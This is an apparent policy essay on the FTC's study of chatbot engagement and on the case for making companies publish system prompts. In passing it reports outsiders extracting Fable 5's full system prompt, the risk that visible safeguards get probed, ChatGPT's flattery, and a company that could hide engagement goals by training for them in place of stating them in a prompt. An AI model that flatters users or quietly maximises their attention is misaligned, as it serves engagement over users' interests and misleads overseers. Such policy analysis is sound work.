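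The FTC also defined a chatbot's "output" to include messages sent outside the app to bring a user back, so its questions about outputs cover notifications too. For each product, it requested monthly figures for daily and monthly users, and for the number and length of chats. The list doesn't include day-30 retention, the share of new users still active 30 days after joining. Knowing that a company has 10 million monthly users and 4 million daily ones doesn't show how many of March's new users were still there in April. The FTC's request for research on engagement might fill that gap.

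Where the FTC told companies to "describe in detail", they had to explain every material change since January 2022, including when it took effect and why they made it, and a company official had to swear to the answers. The answers amount to a private change log that covers training as well as prompts, which is much closer to what an outsider would need than anything the companies publish.

The public has seen the questions and the list of recipients. The FTC said it would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or without naming companies. If it reported that four of the seven companies test new versions for their effect on chat length, someone who uses Grok wouldn't know whether xAI was one of them. In June 2026 the study was still "forthcoming", according to MLex (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that the study could give lawmakers evidence in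 a debate that relies heavily on anecdotes and prominent incidents. He also signalled that the agency would be cautious about enforcement at first.

### Should companies have to publish their prompts?

The Future of Life Institute argues that publishing system prompts lets outside experts test whether safeguards work, and that verifying safety claims or repeating results is hard without them. The New York Times's test of Grok supports this, since reporters needed the dated prompts to measure what each edit did.

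Published text is also easier to check than behaviour, because a reader can see whether a prompt contains a particular line. Lawfare questions whether the government can readily enforce its neutrality standard, since a model can produce a thousand different answers to the same request.

One objection to publishing prompts is that rivals could copy them, which matters because writing a good one takes skill and testing. But secrecy probably does little to stop a determined competitor, since outsiders extracted what appeared to be Fable 5's full prompt within about a day of its launch. A prompt is also far less valuable than a model's weights, which let someone run the model itself. A copied prompt was written for a model the rival doesn't control, and it may work badly on another.

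A published prompt could also help people misuse a chatbot. Anthropic made a similar argument for hiding its limits on Fable 5, saying that people can probe a safeguard they can see. This is a good reason to withhold the exact trigger for a filter on weapons questions, but not a rule about how many questions to ask at the end of a reply. Companies could black out the sensitive passages and mark where they were, so readers would at least know something was missing.

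A rule requiring 30 days' notice of every prompt edit would have prevented OpenAI from trying to curb ChatGPT's flattery on a Sunday night. Publishing each edit on the day it takes effect would avoid this problem, as would an emergency exception like the one in GSA's June draft.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies could comply by moving instructions from the prompt into training. A company that didn't want people to read "keep it engaging" could delete the line and reward longer conversations in post-training. Its published prompt would look better, but its chatbot might hold people's attention more effectively. A publication rule would therefore work best if companies also had to disclose which user signals they train on and whether they consider return visits when choosing between versions. They could disclose both without releasing model weights.
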